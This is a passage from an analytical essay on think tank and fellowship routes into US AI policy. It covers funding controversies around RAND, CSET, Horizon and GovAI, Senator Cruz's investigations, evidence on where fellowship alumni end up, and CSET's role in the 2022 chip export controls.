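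Other critics objected to the network's priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Raji added that a licensing system for advanced AI, which several of the network's experts favored, would entrench the leading companies. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time, and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. CSET's spokeswoman said the center was completely independent in its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms.

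Nobody disputed the main facts about the funding, but the article gives no example of a fellow changing a bill to suit Open Philanthropy or an AI company. Spokespeople for two of the senators with Horizon fellows said the senators made their own decisions, and a third senator's office said its fellow had little involvement in AI policy. The damage came from the appearance of secrecy. In its summary a few days later, Fortune (2023) described the organization as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

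Private advice looks especially bad when a reporter gets hold of it. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed several people a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday said the document wasn't final yet. Moss also tests ideas privately with officials long before he goes public, but Alstott's use of the same practice looked like concealment in Politico's account of a billionaire's network.

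By December the criticism had spread to RAND's work for the government. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* describes growing scrutiny, some of it from inside RAND, of the organization's funding from Open Philanthropy, just as RAND was starting a partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Many of the critics in Politico's coverage wanted stricter rules for AI that people already use. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, attacked some of the same organizations because he wanted fewer rules.

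Senator Ted Cruz began by investigating officials whose salaries came from outside government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from other organizations, including some nonprofits, which can keep paying them. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024), Cruz complained that agencies could get free staff this way while avoiding oversight, since they don't have to report the assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. He asked four agencies for records on people they had brought in to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that government watchdogs had praised the program.

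In September 2024, Cruz (2024) wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in drafting Biden's executive order. He asked for two lists of RAND staff: those who had worked on the order, and those whose pay had come from another organization since January 2021. The second list would have included a junior fellow paid by Horizon even if she had never seen the order. The letter also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, although it had once given OpenAI $30 million. RAND had earlier described its contribution to the order as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), Hiday defended such work as part of RAND's ordinary business of researching important topics and sharing the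 results.

Cruz's evidence included testimony that Alstott had given to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Cruz wrote that all six of Alstott's recommendations had ended up in the order. Mitt Romney, another Republican senator, had reacted very differently at the same hearing, saying that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott had the same employer and expertise in both cases, but Romney found him persuasive, while Cruz, a more powerful senator, later treated Alstott's success with a Democratic president as grounds for suspicion.

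In a November letter to the attorney general, Cruz (2024) argued that GovAI was breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organization, to register with the Justice Department. His evidence was mostly the normal work of a policy center. GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum, lobbied policymakers in Washington and organized a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Cruz added that its leaders lived in Britain and that its American branch had only a "virtual office".

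GovAI told Reuters that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). Cruz's letter doesn't show that the British government directed or paid for GovAI's work in Washington. He mentions only "research collaborations" with the AI Safety Institute. He seems to treat GovAI itself as the foreign principal and concludes that it should register, but the law he quotes would then require GovAI's agents in the United States to register, rather than GovAI.

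His argument about scholarship is more worrying for research organizations based abroad. FARA exempts academic work, but Cruz says the exemption covers only people who do nothing else, and he cites Justice Department advice that any political activity invalidates it. Foreign centers usually open Washington offices to advise American officials. If Cruz is right, they can't rely on the academic exemption once their staff start doing so.

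An accusation like this can do damage before anyone checks it. Cruz released the letter in early December under the heading "Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence". The same week, the law firm Wiley published an alert about it, *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). A cautious staffer who read either might well have postponed a meeting with GovAI.

### How these organizations have fared since 2025

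In January 2025 Trump returned to office and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, but the organizations that Cruz and Politico's critics had attacked kept working in Washington. RAND still got nearly all its American contract and grant income from federal agencies in the year to September 2025. Horizon was recruiting people for executive branch offices in the summer of 2026.

GovAI expanded in Washington and adapted to the new government. Its researchers studied export promotion and how the Department of Labor could carry out its part of Trump's AI Action Plan. It also hired a general counsel, though it doesn't connect the hire with Cruz's letter. *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, the notice for its first Washington fellowship, invited candidates with "a broad set of political perspectives". The notice also listed government bodies and think tanks where GovAI's staff, alumni and affiliates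 had worked, including the National Security Council, RAND and CSET. A young organization can gain credibility from such ties to older ones, much as a new analyst gains it from her employer.

None of this shows how warmly officials received these researchers, and by 2026 parts of the administration were openly hostile to effective altruism, the movement behind much of their funding. Effective altruism encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can, and many of its followers worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of sanctimony, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called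 its ideology "dangerous".

They were attacking the movement, which is wider than any think tank, but a researcher at RAND or GovAI could easily suffer by association. Politico had described Matheny as a leading effective altruist, and Coefficient Giving has close links to the movement. Levine replied in 2023 that many of the researchers the funder supports don't share its concerns about catastrophe. That is fair to individuals, but an official who wants to avoid trouble may not ask what a particular researcher believes. The hostility may also fail to persuade the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

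Suspicion about AI companies' money has also returned. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported in the conservative Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI. Levine called a similar charge about financial motives "misguided" in 2023, but it may now be harder to answer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of Coefficient Giving's money, which she put at $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. If the funder's budget rises with the value of AI companies, researchers who depend on its grants can expect questions about whose interests they serve.

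Changing donors doesn't necessarily help. CSET's list of donors for 2025 included Google.org, Nvidia and Eric Schmidt, but not Coefficient Giving. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network with the one Schmidt had built in Washington and called it "the same playbook". A CSET report in favor of exporting more chips would now invite questions about Nvidia, just as a report on catastrophic risk used to invite questions about Moskovitz.

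### When power changes hands

A university's name has not always been an advantage under Trump, even though universities don't belong to a party. In February 2026, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (Hegseth, 2026) cancelled fellowships that had sent senior officers to civilian institutions for advanced study. Harvard lost 21, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seven and Georgetown, CSET's parent, six. Think tanks lost fellowships too, including four at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and two at the New America Foundation.

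The Georgetown Voice (2026), a student magazine, put the total at 93 fellowships at 22 institutions and quoted Hegseth's complaint about institutions that "undermine the very values" officers swear to defend. The Department of War (2026) gave other reasons, including "significant adversary involvement" and a lack of rigor. Ma (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* that some of the universities were the military's partners on AI and space. Carrie Lee, a former professor in the military's senior education system, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the department was cutting itself off from a major source of research just as it was turning to AI.

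An officer who spends a year at Georgetown meets researchers there and may still take their calls when he runs an office at the Pentagon. Because of Hegseth's order, a researcher who joins CSET now will have fewer chances to make such contacts, although CSET can still publish and officials can still read its work.

Academic prestige also seems to matter more to some presidents than to others. According to 80,000 Hours, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under Biden, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. These figures cover where people studied, and an employer's prestige may work differently, but an administration that cares less about Harvard degrees would probably also care less that a researcher works at Georgetown.

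Partisan affiliation has larger effects, which can help or hurt a researcher. Someone from a think tank close to the governing party has friends in office and a good chance of being considered for a post. When the other party wins, the same affiliation can rule her out of any job that involves political vetting. 80,000 Hours warns that even small signals, such as registering with a party, can matter. Career civil service jobs are supposed to be nonpartisan, but some analysts think recent policies have brought political vetting into that hiring too.

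Working for a nonpartisan organization usually helps a researcher less than working for a party-aligned one when that party wins, but it also does less harm when the party loses. The protection is only partial. RAND is nonpartisan, but Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, and RAND then helped the same White House with its order on AI. Cruz concluded that RAND was on the administration's side. Any organization that succeeds with one administration runs this risk with the next, and one that avoids the risk entirely may have little influence.

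Whether a researcher should accept a partisan label depends partly on when she expects the important decisions to be made. If she thinks most of AI policy will be settled in the next three years, it makes sense to care mainly about the people now in power. Over a thirty-year career, though, power will probably change hands several times, so a researcher planning one would be wise to keep friends in both parties and among career officials.

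### Advice from people with the same funder

Much of the career advice on this route comes from organizations that share a funder with the ones they recommend. Coefficient Giving has funded 80,000 Hours, CSET, GovAI and RAND, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy identifies it as Horizon's initial funder.

The organizations also recommend one another. 80,000 Hours sends its readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a collection of guides that Horizon publishes. Horizon has placed fellows at RAND and CSET. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

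The shared funding doesn't make the advice wrong. 80,000 Hours prefers congressional experience to think tank experience, even though its funder supports think tanks (the funder has also paid for fellows in Congress). But when 80,000 Hours and Horizon both speak well of a post at RAND, a newcomer shouldn't treat them as two independent opinions. She would learn more from a congressional chief of staff or a career official with no connection to the funder, who could tell her which employers' reports people in the office read.

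## Whether research posts lead to government jobs

Many people have left think tanks for government, and think tanks publicize these moves. But a research post is a useful route into government only if it gets people there sooner, or in a more senior job, than another route would have. The advantage should also outlast one administration. Two years in the White House is interesting work, but it isn't much of a government career if no other government job follows the next election.

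The effect of a post on a researcher's chances of entering government at all is the difference between two probabilities:

P(government job if she takes the post) − P(government job if she doesn't).

A policy center can estimate how many of its alumni enter government by following them for some years. Nobody can observe how many would have done so without the post, because they all took it. Suppose that 40 of a center's 100 alumni are in government five years later. If 35 would have got there anyway, the post raised their chances by five percentage points. If 45 would have, it lowered their chances by the same amount, perhaps because some of them liked research and stayed.

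Seniority is just as hard to judge. A researcher who enters an agency as a senior adviser at 31 may be no more senior than a classmate who joined as a junior analyst at 25 and has been promoted since.

### From a research post into government

A researcher may get a government job because a senior colleague took one first. When a program director becomes an assistant secretary, she needs people whose work she already trusts. She may bring a junior colleague with her, or recommend him when other offices ask for candidates.

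The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such case, based on papers released under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's research program on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

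However, Buchanan was a professor with his own program, and a research assistant can expect less. Her boss can bring her into government only if the right party wins and the boss gets a job with positions to fill. If the boss's new office has no vacancies, the assistant gets a good reference and has to find a new supervisor.

Outside money can also fund a researcher's placement in an agency that has no vacant post. Brian O'Neil became a Horizon fellow after a Georgetown master's degree in biological threats and infectious diseases. According to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*, he was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to a placement in the executive branch. The think tank job led toward government in his case because the fellowship included both placements.

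CSET researchers have also worked inside agencies. Ngor Luong, an analyst who studied Chinese technology and AI investment, was a CSET fellow at the State Department while she worked for the center, according to her CSET staff profile. Dahlia Peterson, who studied China's AI-powered surveillance, was also a State Department Fellow, according to CSET. Such placements give researchers experience and contacts they could not get from outside, but they are temporary, and researchers then need an offer of a permanent job.

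When an agency needs someone who knows a narrow subject, a researcher who has published on it may be an obvious candidate. CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* lists years of work on Chinese technology and export controls. Weinstein testified to a congressional commission on China, first as an analyst and later as a research fellow. She and colleagues at another think tank wrote about how the government might stop China from using restricted chips through cloud computing. She then became a senior adviser in the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, also on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

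Weinstein's record suited the job unusually well, and anyone hiring for it could read her work. But the timing also helped, because she was writing about export controls when Washington was becoming very interested in them. An equally good researcher on a quieter subject might have waited years for a suitable vacancy. A newcomer can improve her odds by choosing a subject that a particular office is responsible for, so that at least one employer would want to know about it.

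### Why junior researchers leave

Most junior researchers leave their think tank after two or three years, whether or not they want to join the government. Assistants, who gather data and review literature, are supposed to go on to lead projects and eventually run a program, but they often can't advance because there are few posts between theirs and their supervisors'. Think tanks raise much of their money project by project, and many programs are small, so a grant may pay for a senior fellow and an assistant but not a mid-career researcher.

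Program directors almost always have substantial experience in government or policy. An assistant who hopes to run a think tank program may therefore have to work in government first and then come back.

Some research posts have a time limit. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a notice for a RAND program, lists terms that are typically six months long, with renewals up to three years. Fellows can also spend up to a day a week on projects for RAND's clients, which may be a newcomer's first contact with the officials who commission research.

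Some researchers do win promotion within think tanks. Weinstein rose from analyst to fellow at CSET. GovAI gave more permanent posts to three former Research Scholars, whose original appointments lasted a year, and one of them, John Halstead, now leads its work on modeling threats from AI. Communications and operations staff generally have a clearer path to promotion within a think tank than researchers do, although many of them also leave after a few years.

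A move into government is weak evidence that the think tank helped, because most junior staff have to move on anyway. A research assistant who joins a Senate office after two years may have impressed the senator's staff with her reports. Or her grant may have run out, and she might have got the same job straight from college. Others go to graduate school before looking for a government job, so a check one year after they leave will miss any government job they take later.

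### Where the alumni go

In its annual report, GovAI estimates that about 60% of its former fellows hold lasting jobs in AI governance one year after finishing. The rest are mostly in graduate school, in temporary posts or in other fields, including AI safety more broadly. This is a good result for a three-month program that accepts people without degrees.

The 60% figure doesn't measure how many fellows enter government. GovAI's examples of where its 2025 fellows went include the US Senate, the Foundation for American Innovation, which is a think tank, and the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A fellow who joins Anthropic's policy team and one who joins a Senate committee seem to count equally toward the 60%. GovAI's annual report doesn't give the share who entered government, though GovAI can presumably work it out from its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which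 it has built and plans to use to improve selection and career support.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports an even higher figure in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which says that more than 90% of its "dozens of alumni" have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. That would include fellows who stay on at a think tank, since they work in policy. It could also include a fellow who is placed in a Senate office and then gets a permanent job there, with Horizon's help but without needing a research post.

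Horizon Institute for Public Service says in *Program Director (Talent)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, that it has helped more than 100 experts fill roles at think tanks, in Congress and in agencies. That figure seems to count fellowship placements, which Horizon pays for, so it doesn't show how many hosts would hire a fellow with their own money.

Some alumni go on to another fellowship. A hand-built dataset of public profiles covers 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including GovAI's. Of these, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards, and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. Among GovAI's 118 fellows, 12 did another afterwards. The true share who go on to another is probably a little higher, because some of the 647 were still in their fellowships.

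A second fellowship can be sensible, since three months is a short time to change careers and some people need six. But each new fellowship brings another application and another move, usually with no promise of a job at the end. Someone with rent to pay may have to give up before an equally able person who can afford to wait.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published what each of its twelve 2024 fellows did next. None reported a new job in the US government. Chris Covino stayed on as a contracted adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Christian Chung, who had spent more than ten years as a government foreign affairs analyst, went to a RAND fellowship alongside his doctorate. Seven of the twelve went to think tanks, nonprofits or universities, and one went to Microsoft. According to IAPS, one of the others planned to look for a job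 in British AI policy, and the rest continued in existing jobs or affiliations.

Eleven of the twelve fellows were working in AI governance, generously defined, or about to start, but none had taken a new job in the federal bureaucracy. These figures are weak evidence about the route in general. Three of the fellows took jobs in Berlin, Brussels and Paris, so they were probably never aiming for the American government. The fellowship also ended in October 2024, a few months before the federal hiring freeze, and IAPS reported only where fellows went first.

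CSET and RAND employ far more researchers than IAPS, but neither seems to publish a full count of where they go next. CSET keeps pages for individual alumni. *AI Policy Research Resident*, a job notice for RAND's technology and security center, lists employers of former researchers, including the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, the bureau that runs export controls, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The list doesn't show how many went to each.

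The share who leave for AI companies is uncertain. A quick estimate from data on nine fellowships put about 30 people, or 4.5%, at the leading companies, not counting those on the companies' safety teams. A third of the people in the data came through MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, so the share among governance fellows could be quite different. The estimate also relied on personal judgment and on AI tools to extract the data. It suggests that most fellows don't go straight to these companies, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the figure for governance researchers is 3% or 12%.

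### Appointments under four administrations

Records of presidential appointments make think tanks look like a much better route into government. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of the State Department's assistant secretaries came from think tanks. By January 2018, at least 66 employees and alumni of the Heritage Foundation had joined Trump's first administration, several in posts requiring Senate confirmation. President Biden appointed more than 100 former think tank employees early in his term.

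These counts start with people who got the jobs, so they show how likely an appointee is to have worked at a think tank. A newcomer needs to know how likely someone at a think tank is to become an appointee, and that chance may be very small even if most appointees have worked at one. "60% of assistant secretaries" therefore doesn't mean that think tank staff have a 60% chance of being appointed. Washington has more than a hundred think tanks. If 100 of them employed an average of 50 people each, 100 appointments would equal 2% of their 5,000 staff. The real share could be higher or lower, and many of the appointees had left their think tanks years earlier.

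The appointees were also mostly senior already. The day after Biden's inauguration, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, named nine of its experts and alumni who were joining the government. Four were leaving senior posts at the center, one as director of studies and three as heads of research programs. Two were adjunct fellows, a role that is usually part-time and often unpaid. The other three, including former chief executive Victoria Nuland, had already left the center. The announcement covered senior appointments, so it would not have included research assistants who got lower-level jobs (CNAS, 2021).

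Harvard's Belfer Center was more liberal about whom it claimed. Its *Center Alumni Tapped to Serve the Nation* (2021) lists more than a dozen members of the center's community in Biden's administration. They included a former executive director, but also two non-resident fellows and a graduate student who had been a liaison for two projects. Another was Caitlin Conley, an Army major who had led a project on election security as a student. She had spent over a decade in special operations, and the Defense Department had lent her to the National Security Council. Her time at Harvard may well have helped her get the White House assignment, but she had a government job long before she had a connection with the center.

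No comparable count seems to exist for Trump's second administration, but some researchers have joined it. Dean Ball, a former fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that Trump, like Biden, had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire AI experts. Still, researchers whose employer or politics the administration dislikes could reasonably doubt that it would hire them.

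### Matheny, Brandt and Ball

Jason Matheny founded CSET, a university policy center, then went to the White House and later became head of RAND. His career is weaker evidence than it first appears that such centers lead to government jobs, because he was a senior official before he founded CSET. The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny* lists his earlier posts as assistant director of national intelligence and head of IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the intelligence services. Before that, he had worked at Oxford, Princeton and the World Bank, among other places, and co-founded two biotechnology companies.

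At the White House, Matheny became deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Running CSET surely kept him in contact with people and subjects relevant to those jobs. But it can't have first got him into government, and someone with his record might have received the same offer while working almost anywhere.

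The same is true of Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow who joined the National Security Council as senior director for technology. According to Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*, he had already served on the council's staff and written speeches for a secretary of defense. Think tanks give people like Matheny and Chhabra somewhere to do serious work between government jobs, and the government gets them back with fresh ideas. This has little bearing on the prospects of a 24-year-old who has never worked in government.

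Jessica Brandt's career is a better example of think tank work as a stepping stone. Her first job after college was in outreach at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Apart from work abroad and a master's degree, she spent most of the following years at think tanks. At the Brookings Institution, she assisted its president, Strobe Talbott, who knew Russia well, and watched him run the organization. She then led research on foreign influence for a team at the German Marshall Fund, and returned to Brookings as policy director for AI and emerging technology.

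While at Brookings, Brandt was one of several people arguing that the government needed a better way to deal with foreign influence operations. Congress authorized and funded a new center. Brandt recalls in CFR's *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* that the director of national intelligence then called to ask whether she wanted to lead it. She joined the government in 2023 as the center's first director.

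Brandt might have risen as far by joining an intelligence agency after college, but probably not by the same age and in a job so close to her interests. Her research and management experience both matched the vacancy, which she had helped to create. But getting the job took her well over a decade and a good deal of luck. There was only one such job, so her colleagues who made the same argument about foreign influence did not get it. Brandt entered government at the top, left within a few years, and has since gone back to CFR.

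Dean Ball began writing as a research fellow at Mercatus, according to *Biography*, a page on his website. He also wrote a newsletter on AI and articles for newspapers and magazines. He then joined the White House science office, where he was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan that Trump announced in July 2025, and he advised the National Science Foundation on AI. After leaving the government, he took fellowships at the Foundation for American Innovation, the Heritage Foundation and Fathom.

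Ball's Mercatus fellowship and his newsletter may each have helped him get the White House job, but he could have written the newsletter without the fellowship. An official deciding whether to hire him could read years of his opinions on AI and see whether they suited the administration. If the writing mattered most, another researcher could get much of the benefit of a think tank by publishing good work on her own, provided she could support herself.

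Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The team studies risks from advanced AI, AI's effects on jobs, and how AI companies should relate to governments. A month later, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, listed him as both OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures and a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

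Non-resident fellows are seldom paid much and may do little of the think tank's daily work. The fellowship gives them a respectable affiliation and lets the think tank list another impressive name on its website. A count of think tank researchers who moved to AI companies would include Ball, and a count of company employees who work at think tanks might too. Dina calls him a policy operator and "not a researcher", but his website describes him as a researcher on AI.

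Matheny, Brandt and Ball all went to think tanks after leaving government, either during the term of the president they had served or soon after it. Buchanan served throughout Biden's term, including as special adviser on AI, and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. For senior appointees, a lasting advantage therefore usually means being able to return to government. Matheny has already returned once, but it is too early to say whether the others will.

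### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The organizations' records don't include people who wanted the same careers but did not get the research post. The best study with a comparison group is about fellowships inside government. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of applicants to four American programs, including the Presidential Management Fellows program, which Trump ended in 2025. It compared fellows with finalists who either received no offer or found no placement, using career histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles.

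The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much more common government jobs became among fellows after the program, and then subtracted the change among finalists over the same years:

(fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before).

If, hypothetically, the share of fellows working in government rose by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%, and the share of finalists rose by 30, from 20% to 50%, the estimated effect of the fellowship would be the difference, 30 percentage points. Subtracting the finalists' increase removes the part of the fellows' increase that would have happened anyway, as long as the two shares would have changed by similar amounts without the fellowship.

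The actual estimate was also 30 percentage points in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed with time but was still statistically significant eight years, or two presidential terms, after the program began, so the advantage outlasted an administration. Finalists who were not selected were more likely than fellows to work in universities, consulting, law or other private work.

Yet 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards, without having done the fellowship. People who reach the last round of a government fellowship are capable and want to work in government. If a think tank attracts similar people, it could truthfully report that most of its alumni had served in government, even if it had not helped them get those jobs.

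The comparison may overstate the fellowship's effect. Selectors may have preferred candidates who seemed more committed to public service, and finalists who were losing interest may not have tried hard to find a placement. But small differences among finalists are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large and persistent.

Think tanks should not be credited with the same effect. Fellows in the four programs worked beside civil servants for a year or two, and in some cases the agency could hire them directly at the end. A researcher at CSET normally gets neither advantage. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos argued that many people already want government jobs but have trouble getting them because ordinary hiring is slow and confusing. If she is right, these fellowships are valuable mainly because they get people past that process, which most research posts don't do. Someone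 who mainly wants a government career and has to choose between a research post and a funded placement in an agency should probably take the placement.

But work inside government doesn't always lead to a long stay. The researcher Sarah Schacht studied 438 people who were fellows between 2011 and 2019 in three programs that bring technologists and other specialists into government. Only 76, or 17%, were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. About 20% had become vendors to the government within two years. Schacht suggests that some fellows saw the program as a break from their usual careers, and that others began looking for a permanent job too late. Fellows needed to start looking six to eight months before the fellowship ended.

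Schacht had no comparison group, so 17% could be a good or a disappointing result. If 5% of similar technologists would otherwise have been in government by then, the programs more than tripled the share. The records in the table have little in common.

| Record | People covered | What it counts | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Fellowship alumni | Longer-term AI governance role after a year | About 60% | None |
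| Horizon Institute for Public Service | "Dozens" of alumni | Full-time role in policy or government | Over 90% | None |
| Nine fellowships | 647 current and former fellows | Another fellowship afterwards | 11.1% | None |
| IAPS | 12 fellows from 2024 | New US government job within months | 0 | None |
| Schacht, in FedManager | 438 government fellows | Still in government two jobs later | 17% | None |
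| Linos and colleagues | 2,141 fellows and finalists | Government job in the year after the fellowship | 30 points more than finalists | Finalists |

Career records are also incomplete. Schacht could find no public trace of a surprising number of former fellows within a year of their leaving. People whose careers are going well tend to update their profiles and answer alumni surveys, so these records probably make a program look better than it is. They can also make it look worse, since someone who has joined an intelligence agency may prefer not to have a public profile. A think tank's press releases are more obviously biased, because think tanks don't announce former research assistants' unsuccessful applications to government agencies.

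Some fellows already work in government when they start. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a serving official of Britain's AI Security Institute. If he is still an official in 2027, a count of alumni in government that ignores earlier jobs will include him, even though the fellowship did not lead to his post.

GovAI could find out a good deal by applying the finalist method to its own program. It would follow the candidates it accepted and those it rejected in the last round, and count government jobs separately from jobs at companies and think tanks. A single year would not be enough. With 81 fellows, 81 finalists and about 30% of each group in government, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

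1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 81) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. That would reveal an effect as large as the one Linos and colleagues found, but an effect of five points would be lost in the noise. Four years of cohorts that size would cut the margin to about seven points, and it would take roughly eight to bring it down to five.

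## Influencing policy without joining government

A think tank researcher may change policy without ever working in government. But a research post substitutes for a government job only if the researcher achieves something that would otherwise have required one.

Suppose the Commerce Department plans to restrict exports of chips above a certain speed, and an outside analyst notices that buyers could get around the rule by linking slower chips together. She writes to the official in charge, who changes the rule. If nobody in the department would have noticed in time, she has done the work of an extra employee without joining it. If someone there had already drafted the same change, her letter made no difference. And if the department ignores her until she takes a job there and changes the rule herself, her research post at most helped her get that job.

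Some think tanks outside AI policy have a good claim to have changed policy from outside government. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in Washington helped develop, and then championed, a proposal for infant formula manufacturers to bid for contracts with a federal nutrition program. The Agriculture Department puts the savings at $1.8 billion a year. The center also devised a way for states to enroll eligible food stamp applicants in Medicaid almost automatically, which enrolled more than 600,000 people in the first half of 2014. AI policy has no example this clear, partly because the field is young and partly because many of its best-known researchers have gone into government.

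### How outsiders reach officials

The method that takes the fewest resources is the private memo of a page or two that Todd Moss, a former State Department official, writes to get one person to do one thing. Its timing matters as much as its length, and a memo that arrives on the morning of a meeting is probably too late. On Moss's first day at the State Department, his boss warned him that the enemy was "right here in the building", and he came to see policymaking largely as getting different parts of the government to agree. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that anyone who walks into a meeting without knowing what the others think has already lost, because the others have negotiated beforehand.

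Outsiders can also put agencies in touch with one another. They talk to people in several agencies, so they often learn what one is planning before officials in another do. Moss passes on such news as a favor, and the people he helps give him information in return. These relationships take years to build. Some of his contacts were congressional interns when he met them and now hold very influential jobs.

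Testimony to Congress is public and usually brief. Saif Khan was a research fellow at CSET when he testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2021. His written statement, *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (Khan, 2021), is a few pages long and covers research funding, immigration, chips and AI safety. It recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in half a sentence, with a footnote to a much longer CSET brief. Such a short mention was unlikely to change a senator's mind, but Senate staff now had a document to read and someone to call.

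A researcher can go beyond recommending an idea and draft the wording for a bill or an order. This saves work for an aide who likes the idea and would otherwise have to write the text. The researcher may also settle details that a general recommendation leaves open, such as which AI models a reporting rule covers.

An agency that commissions a study already wants the findings, but the researcher seldom has a say in what the agency does with them. According to On Think Tanks, these agencies usually see taking the proposals through government as their own job, and rarely pay the think tank to help.

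Outsiders can also collect facts that agencies lack. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an early CSET brief, traced the supply chain for AI chips and identified the main chokepoint as photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, so an official who wanted to slow China's chip industry could learn from the brief that those were the two governments to approach.

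### CSET and the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) names CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up, as the two most influential institutions outside the administration in developing such policies. His judgment appears in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

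CSET's main proposal is in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), the brief that Khan cited to the senators. Khan argued that the United States and its allies should stop China from building advanced chip factories but keep selling it most chips. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, and the allies could refuse to supply its military or surveillance programs while still selling to ordinary businesses. He wanted the allies to act together and warned against unilateral controls where other countries could supply the same goods.

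The administration adopted only part of this.

| Subject | Khan, January 2021 | Commerce Department, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Refuse licenses by default, jointly with allies | Refused licenses by default, before the allies had agreed |
| Finished AI chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use; block military and other dangerous uses | Refused licenses by default for the most powerful chips |
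| Chips made abroad with American technology | One option for enforcing targeted limits | Covered by the controls |

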